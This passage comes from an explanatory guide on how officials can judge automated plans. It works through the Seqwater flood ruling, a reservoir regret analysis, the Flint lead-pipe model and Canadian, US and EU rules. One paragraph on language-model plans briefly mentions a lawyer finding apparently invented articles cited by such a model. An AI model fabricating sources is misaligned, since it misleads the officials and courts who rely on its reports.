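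The Seqwater case depended largely on how bad a decision has to be before a public authority is liable. Queensland law normally requires reasonable care, but section 36 of its Civil Liability Act sets a lower standard for public authorities in some cases. There, a decision is wrongful only if no authority with the same functions could properly have considered it reasonable. The trial judge held that this protection didn't apply, according to *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, a note by Crown Law, the state's legal office. The appeal judges held that it did apply and that Seqwater hadn't breached the lower standard, according to the law firm Barry Nilsson's *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (2021).

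The appeal ruling protects engineers who make a reasonable choice that turns out badly, which is fair, since one flood can't prove that a forecast was good enough to act on. But the ruling is weak evidence that the choice was right, because a choice can be reasonable and still be worse than the alternative. The final ruling came more than ten years after the flood, so officials who decide to wait should write down, that same night, the forecast they had, the threshold they used and why they thought waiting was better.

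## How can officials judge whether a machine's plan is worth adopting?

A program can forecast a river correctly and still propose a bad plan for dealing with it, so officials have to judge the plan separately. They can do much of this without understanding the program's code, by asking seven questions:

1. Is this the problem we have?
2. Who chose the objective?
3. Does the plan beat a simple rule, and what we do now?
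4. Does it still look good if the assumptions change?
5. Who loses?
6. Can we try it on a small scale and go back?
7. Who can contest it or stop it?

Questions about the problem and the objective come first because a bad answer to either makes the other questions pointless. Suppose a program finds a faster driving route out of a town where 300 residents have no car. Even an excellent route won't help those residents leave. Asking who chose the objective reveals the value choices in the calculation. If the objective was a default setting that a supplier's engineer left in place, the council should choose its own and run the program again.

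Officials then need to compare the plan with both the agency's present practice and a simple rule that anyone could follow, such as inspecting the oldest bridges first. Present practice isn't enough by itself, because it may be so poor that almost any plan would beat it. The comparison is fair only if officials test all three on the same past cases and the program wasn't trained on those cases.

Officials need a plan's results broken down by place and group, because an average can hide who loses. The people affected may also know of losses that nobody has recorded.

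A city can try a new order of road repairs in two districts for a month and go back to the old one if it works badly. It can't test a dam this way, so the rest of the argument for building one has to be stronger. For both plans, people outside the team that bought the program need a way to object, and somebody needs the power to stop the plan.

### Three plans for a reservoir

Testing a plan under changed assumptions takes some arithmetic. Suppose a program has designed plan M for running a reservoir, and the water authority's engineers have designed plans R and S. The table shows each plan's yearly cost, including flood damage, in millions of dollars.

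| Plan | Normal year (80%) | Wet year (15%) | Extreme year (5%) | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 10 | 20 | 90 | 15.5 | 50 |
| R | 15 | 22 | 40 | 17.3 | 5 |
| S | 30 | 35 | 45 | 31.5 | 20 |

The average weights each cost by the chance of that kind of year. For M it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 90 = 15.5, the lowest of the three. A program set to minimise average cost would therefore propose M.

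Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. In an extreme year, M costs $90 million and R, the best plan, costs $40 million, so M's regret is $50 million. R's largest regret is $5 million, in a normal year, when M is cheaper.

M's lead depends heavily on the 5%. Outside extreme years, M is cheaper than R by about $4.53 million on average, and in an extreme year R is cheaper by $50 million. If q is the chance of an extreme year, and normal and wet years keep their proportions, the two plans cost the same on average when

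(1 − q) × 4.53 = q × 50

This gives a q of about 8.3%, or one year in twelve. If extreme years are more common than that, M is no longer the cheapest plan.

The authority probably can't tell whether the chance of an extreme year is 5% or 8%. If its 5% estimate comes from two extreme years in forty, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%, even in a stable climate. So the program's ranking of M as the cheapest plan depends on the assumption that extreme years will be rare.

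R is cheaper than S in every kind of year. S looks cautious because its costs vary least, but it is worth considering only if it has a benefit not shown in the table, such as protecting fish.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert of RAND has helped develop this kind of test into a method called robust decision making. It is meant for deep uncertainty, which Lempert defines to include disagreement about how likely different futures are or how actions lead to consequences. The usual approach is to predict the future first and then find the best plan for it. Lempert argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) that seeking predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, with wicked problems such as climate change.

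In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed plan, use a computer to test it against a very large number of plausible futures, and look for the conditions in which it does badly. Then they revise the plan or design another, and test again. For the reservoir, they might vary rainfall, demand for water and the price of repairs, and report that M fails if extreme years come more often than one in twelve. The authority can then debate whether extreme years are likely to be that frequent, which is a narrower question than how the climate will change. Seven American states took part in a study that used this method to look for ways to protect water supplies in the Colorado River Basin.

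In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) define robustness as giving up a little expected performance for a large improvement in the worst cases. R fits this definition. It costs $1.8 million a year more than M on average if the 5% is right, but saves $50 million in an extreme year.

Critics object that the method can favour overly cautious plans. The objection is strongest against the simple rule of choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, because that rule ignores how likely each future is. Even if extreme years came once in 10,000 years, the rule would still select R, and the authority would pay about $4.5 million a year to avoid a $50 million loss that would almost certainly not occur for generations. Anyone who can add a severe enough future to the list can also push the choice towards caution.

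A short list of plans makes this worse. If nobody had thought of R, S would be the best plan in an extreme year. M's largest regret would then be $45 million and S's would be $20 million, so an authority following the rule would choose S. It would spend twice as much on average as it would under M, although S is cheaper on average only if extreme years make up at least about 30% of years.

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared robust, optimal and precautionary approaches using a simple model of a polluted lake. The lake could suddenly turn murky and fill with algae if pollution passed an unknown threshold. They concluded that robust strategies may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options. A reservoir authority with good records may therefore not need the method, and one with only M and S should probably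 look for a third plan before it pays for S.

Despite this objection, officials can still use the test, because they don't have to follow the smallest-regret rule. They can tell the council that R costs $1.8 million a year more if the 5% is right and let it decide whether the protection is worth that. As with the cost-loss rule, a small town that one bad year could bankrupt has more reason to pay for the protection than a national agency does.

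### Lead pipes in Flint

In April 2014, a state-appointed manager running Flint, Michigan, switched the city's water supply from Detroit's system to the Flint River to save money. Nobody treated the river water properly, so it corroded old pipes and carried lead into people's taps. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz recount in *Getting the Lead Out* (2020) that officials dismissed residents' complaints about the water's colour and smell as anecdotal. The city went back to Detroit's water after 18 months but still had to replace the service lines (the pipes that connect each building to the water main) that contained lead or galvanised steel.

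Nobody knew where Flint's lead pipes were. The city had more than 100,000 handwritten index cards and a set of marked maps, but *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) shows that these records were unreliable. Crews checked 1,489 homes that the records listed as having copper lines, and a quarter had another material in at least part of the line.

Jacob Abernethy, a computer scientist, and Eric Schwartz, a professor of marketing, led a team of volunteers who built a model that uses property data, the old records, water tests and the results of earlier digs. A machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees gives each home a probability of having a dangerous line. A second statistical step adjusts the probabilities by neighbourhood and keeps precincts with few digs close to the city average. Crews enter what they find at each dig in an app, and the team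 runs the model again. A home's age, value and location turned out to be the most informative facts about it.

The first data was misleading because the city had started with homes where it expected lead. Of the first 171 digs in the main programme, 165 found lead. A model that learned only from such homes would predict far too much lead elsewhere. The team therefore asked for checks across the city with hydrovac trucks, which loosen soil with a water jet and suck it up. A hydrovac check cost as little as $250, while a full dig that found only copper cost $2,500. Even so, the team estimated in late 2016 that 20,600 to 37,100 lines needed replacing. The final count was about 13,000, though it may not cover the same homes, since about a third of the city's homes were empty.

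By the end of 2017, crews in Flint had inspected 8,833 homes and replaced lines at 6,228 of them, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The hit rate, meaning the share of digs that found a dangerous line, was about 70% overall and above 80% in the last months of the year. It doesn't measure what share of all dangerous lines the crews found.

The city then gave AECOM, a large engineering firm, a $5 million contract to speed up the work. The old team's contract had ended in October and AECOM did not get its own until 28 December, so the two never worked side by side. Schwartz said he had offered AECOM a score for every address and sent its project manager, Alan Wong, five emails that went unanswered. Wong said his company had only a heat map.

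The city also had political reasons for digging elsewhere. Mayor Karen Weaver asked AECOM to work in every ward, and Wong said the administration didn't want to explain to council members why their districts had no crews. Weaver later told the firm to dig at every house on the blocks it selected. By mid-December 2018, crews had explored 10,531 properties and found dangerous lines at 1,567, or 15%. Between January and August, they dug only 163 times in the Fifth Ward, where experts expected the most remaining lead, and found lead 156 times. They dug 1,220 times in the Second Ward and found it 46 times.

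Residents had good reasons to distrust a prediction. Officials had ignored them when they said something was wrong with the water. In mid-2018 crews found lead in pipes that had seemed to be copper when checked by hydrovac, which digs a small hole and can miss a section of lead. People also watched crews dig next door and leave. "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine," Weaver remembered them saying. Wong didn't believe residents would trust a computer model. Weaver abandoned hydrovac checks and decided to have every active line in the city dug up, so that no resident would have to wonder whether theirs contained lead.

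Some residents wanted the model back. Arthur Woodson told the city council that the managers "should've been using the model" and complained that residents had never been able to speak to AECOM (Water Online, 2019).

Local pastors, a resident and two national groups, one of them the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), sued over Flint's water in 2016. A settlement the next year required the city to replace the pipes, and in February 2019 the city agreed to use the model again. NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* says the city had to start with up to 5,200 addresses that the model rated most likely to have dangerous lines. Webb and his colleagues report that the hit rate nearly returned to its earlier level.

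In 2020 the city refused to dig in two neighbourhoods with 180 homes, except at six addresses, because its records suggested that the homes were too new to have lead. But the model predicted dangerous lines at 48 of the homes, and three of eight earlier digs there had found one. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) required the city to offer excavation to all the homes. The judge wrote that the likelihood of finding lead addresses "only the question of priority".

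The city kept missing deadlines. NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri* reports that the court held it in contempt in March 2024 and that the state later took over the work. Replacements under the settlement ended in July 2025, but the State of Michigan (2026) reports that crews had found roughly 500 more lead lines during the work. Crews inspected the last line at the end of July 2026. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) gives the final count: about 31,930 addresses excavated, 11,600 lead lines replaced, 1,380 cut and capped, and 18,950 lines that were copper throughout.

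### How much did the model help?

Comparing 70% with 15% makes the model look better than it was, because the 2018 programme seems to have done worse than chance. About 37% of the homes that crews had excavated by October 2020 had dangerous lines, as did about 41% of those in the final count. Random digging from the start would have had a hit rate in that range. Without the homes that crews had inspected by the end of 2017, the figures fall to about 20% and 29%, so AECOM's crews could probably have beaten their 15% by choosing addresses at random. These are rough estimates from counts that may not cover the same homes.

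The model was only one reason for the good results of 2017. Abernethy and his colleagues say that the model strongly influenced which homes got a hydrovac check but had less effect on the choice of which homes got new pipes, in which politics and logistics mattered more.

The team also compared the model with what crews had done in 2016 and 2017. In a simulation with the same homes, using the model cut the total cost per successful replacement from $5,818 to $5,196, a saving of 10.7%. But a much simpler rule, checking every home by hydrovac before sending anyone to replace the line, would cost $5,325, only about 2% more than using the model. That figure is low partly because it assumes that 77% of homes need a new line and that every hydrovac check works. In practice, 20% to 25% of the checks failed, usually because of paving, and others missed lead.

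The model was better at ranking places than at predicting how much lead they had. In the five precincts where crews dug most in 2018, its probabilities implied about 300 dangerous lines in 1,565 digs, according to figures from Webb and colleagues, but crews found about 130. In the five precincts with the highest predictions, crews dug only 74 times and nearly always found lead. A city could rely on the model to decide where to dig next, but would have needed to be more careful when using it to set a budget.

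Webb and his colleagues also work out what a low hit rate costs. A replacement costs $5,000 and a dig that finds only copper costs $3,000, so the cost of replacing N lines at a hit rate of r is

C = 5,000 × N + 3,000 × N × (1/r − 1)

At 80% this comes to $5,750 per line, and at 15% to $22,000. The formula is right, but the city saves money only if it stops digging once it has found the lead. Flint had promised to check every home. At $3,000 each, 18,950 digs that found copper would cost about $57 million in any order. The model's main benefit in Flint was therefore that families with lead pipes could get new ones sooner. According to Route Fifty, the city might have removed nearly all the remaining lead during 2018 if it had kept to the 2017 method.

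Most of these evaluations come from people who built the model, and Abernethy and Schwartz started a company in 2019 to sell such predictions. But the excavation records are public because of the lawsuit, so others can check the comparison.

### The appraisal applied to Flint

Flint had to find the lead quickly and convince every household that its water was safe. The model could help only with the first. If a home has a 5% chance of a dangerous line, the city has a good reason to send this month's crew elsewhere, but the family still doesn't know whether its own line is dangerous. Much of the argument between Weaver and the modellers came from treating these two problems as one.

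The city and the state jointly appointed the team that ran the replacement programme, and its main objective was to remove as many dangerous lines as the money allowed. The modellers built their ranking to serve that objective. A ranking based only on the chance of finding a dangerous line gives a home with a baby the same priority as a home with one healthy adult. The programme's managers had earlier given priority to homes with young children and old people. The council could have asked for a list that combined both criteria, but nobody seems to have put that choice to the public.

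The plan performed much better than the 2018 practice but only slightly better than the simple hydrovac rule. Its ranking of neighbourhoods held up as the data grew from a few hundred unrepresentative digs to thousands across the city, although the early estimate of the total did not hold up.

The model's plan would have made people in the outer wards wait longer to learn that their pipes were copper, while Weaver's plan made people with lead pipes wait longer to have them removed. Waiting with a lead pipe is clearly worse for your health, but nobody in the outer wards could be sure whether their own pipes were lead or copper.

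The city could also have tried the plan without committing to it, because it can change the order of digs every month. In early 2018 it could have sent most crews to the highest-rated addresses and kept one in each ward. Council members would have had some work to show in their districts, and after a few weeks the city could have seen how much keeping a crew in each ward lowered the hit rate.

Flint did worst on letting people contest the plan. Residents couldn't reach AECOM, and it took a year and a lawsuit to reverse the decision to drop the model. NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains* describes a public map that shows the known or likely pipe material at each home and grew out of discussions in May 2019. A map like that in 2017 would have let people see why a crew had skipped their homes.

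In 2018, the model's plan was worth adopting to decide where to dig first, but not to exclude any home. Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues* (2019) reports that Schwartz himself welcomed the mayor's plan to check every line and wanted the model used to set the order.

### Plans from language models

An optimisation program usually gives the same plan whenever it gets the same data. A language model given the same data twice may propose opening the north gate the first time and the south gate the second, and it can produce a fluent argument for either. Officials should therefore run the same request at least ten times, in separate conversations so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. They should also reword the request and change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options.

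If seven of ten runs favour the north gate and three favour the south, the choice is less settled than any single answer suggests. Ten identical answers are encouraging, but a model that gave a different answer a quarter of the time would still produce them about once in every eighteen sets of ten runs. A model can also repeat the same mistake every time, so agreement between runs can't replace a check against the facts.

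Somebody also has to open each document the plan cites and find the passage that supports the claim. That is how the lawyer in the teenage-pregnancy case discovered the apparently invented articles. Officials should treat a number without a source as a guess. If a language model had proposed plan M for the reservoir, they would need to trace the 5%, because the recommendation depends on it. Officials should also redo the arithmetic in a spreadsheet, which takes minutes. It is harder to work out what the model didn't read, since a plan can have perfect references and still omit last year's inspection of the dam.

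### What fits into an hour

In an emergency officials can't do all of this, but each question has a short version.

| Question | Within an hour | Needs longer |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Ask a crew on site whether this is their problem | Ask the residents |
| Objective | Find out what the program is maximising | Debate it in public |
| Rivals | Compare with doing nothing and with the existing emergency plan | Test all three on past cases |
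| Assumptions | Halve and double the most doubtful numbers | Run thousands of futures |
| Losers | Mark the worst-off places on a map and phone one of them | Consult each group |
| Trial | Start in one district if the danger allows | Run a pilot for a month |
| Stopping | Name one person who can halt the plan | Set up a complaints procedure |

For the reservoir, halving and doubling the 5% figure would have been enough. At 10%, M costs more than R on average, so officials would have learned within minutes that the plan depends on that figure. Ten runs of a language model can be done at the same time, and two people can trace the three or four sources that matter most, though probably not all forty.

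If nobody can find out within the hour what the program is maximising, officials should normally use the plan they already have. It may be worse, but people have at least argued about its aims and practised it. An agency that regularly relies on a program should do the longer tests before the season starts, so that it has only the day's data to check when a decision is urgent.

### What the rules require beforehand

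Some governments require an agency to answer part of this question before it uses a system. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system goes into production and publish the result. They must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

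The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores an automated system and places it on one of four levels. The level depends on the system's effects on rights, health, economic interests and the "ongoing sustainability of an ecosystem", how long those effects last, and whether they can be reversed. An older copy of the same page describes decisions at the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and those at the highest as "irreversible and perpetual". Higher levels require more safeguards. For example, a department must have a system peer reviewed if it is at level 2 or above, according to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

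The directive considers ecosystems and reversibility, which suits environmental decisions well, but its scope is limited. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits it to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that can affect legal rights, privileges or interests. This covers a program that helps decide whether a mine gets a permit, but may not cover one that helps draft a national flood strategy, even if the strategy changes the landscape more than the mine does.

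The main US rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect such things as civil rights, health, safety or critical infrastructure. Before using such a system, a federal agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers its purpose, expected benefit, data and possible harms. The agency must also monitor the system, train the staff who use it and, where appropriate, offer people a way to appeal.

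Stating an expected benefit, as the memorandum requires, comes close to showing whether the plan beats present practice, but an agency could do it without comparing the system with a simple rule. Unlike the Canadian assessment, the memorandum doesn't list damage to ecosystems among the effects that make a system high-impact, although the version it replaced did mention the environment. A program that ranked sites for a pipeline might therefore escape the stricter duties if it endangered a wetland but no people. Agencies can also waive particular requirements and exempt small pilots. The pilot exemption makes small trials easier, but it would be a loophole if a pilot never ended.

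The European Union's AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. These include emergency dispatch and safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Developers of these systems must manage risks, document the data, allow for human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For these uses, developers can do the assessment themselves, so it is weaker evidence than an outside test.

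A public body that uses a dispatch system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights, describing who might be harmed, how people will oversee the system and how anyone can complain. This covers quite well the questions of who might lose and how they can contest a plan. The Act exempts critical infrastructure from this assessment, so a town that used AI to control its water supply would have to explain less about who might lose than one that used it to send ambulances. That difference is hard to justify if a mistake could leave a district without water.

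Article 46 lets a national authority allow a high-risk system into service before the conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life, the environment or key infrastructure. If there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, a civil protection authority can start using the system without permission and request it during or soon after use. If permission is refused, the authority must stop immediately and discard the system's results. This is sensible for a forecast or a map, but it works less well for dispatch, because discarding the results doesn't undo sending an ambulance to the wrong street.

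In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for the high-risk uses on this list from August of that year to December 2027. Until then, a fire service that wants evidence from its supplier will have to ask for it in the contract.
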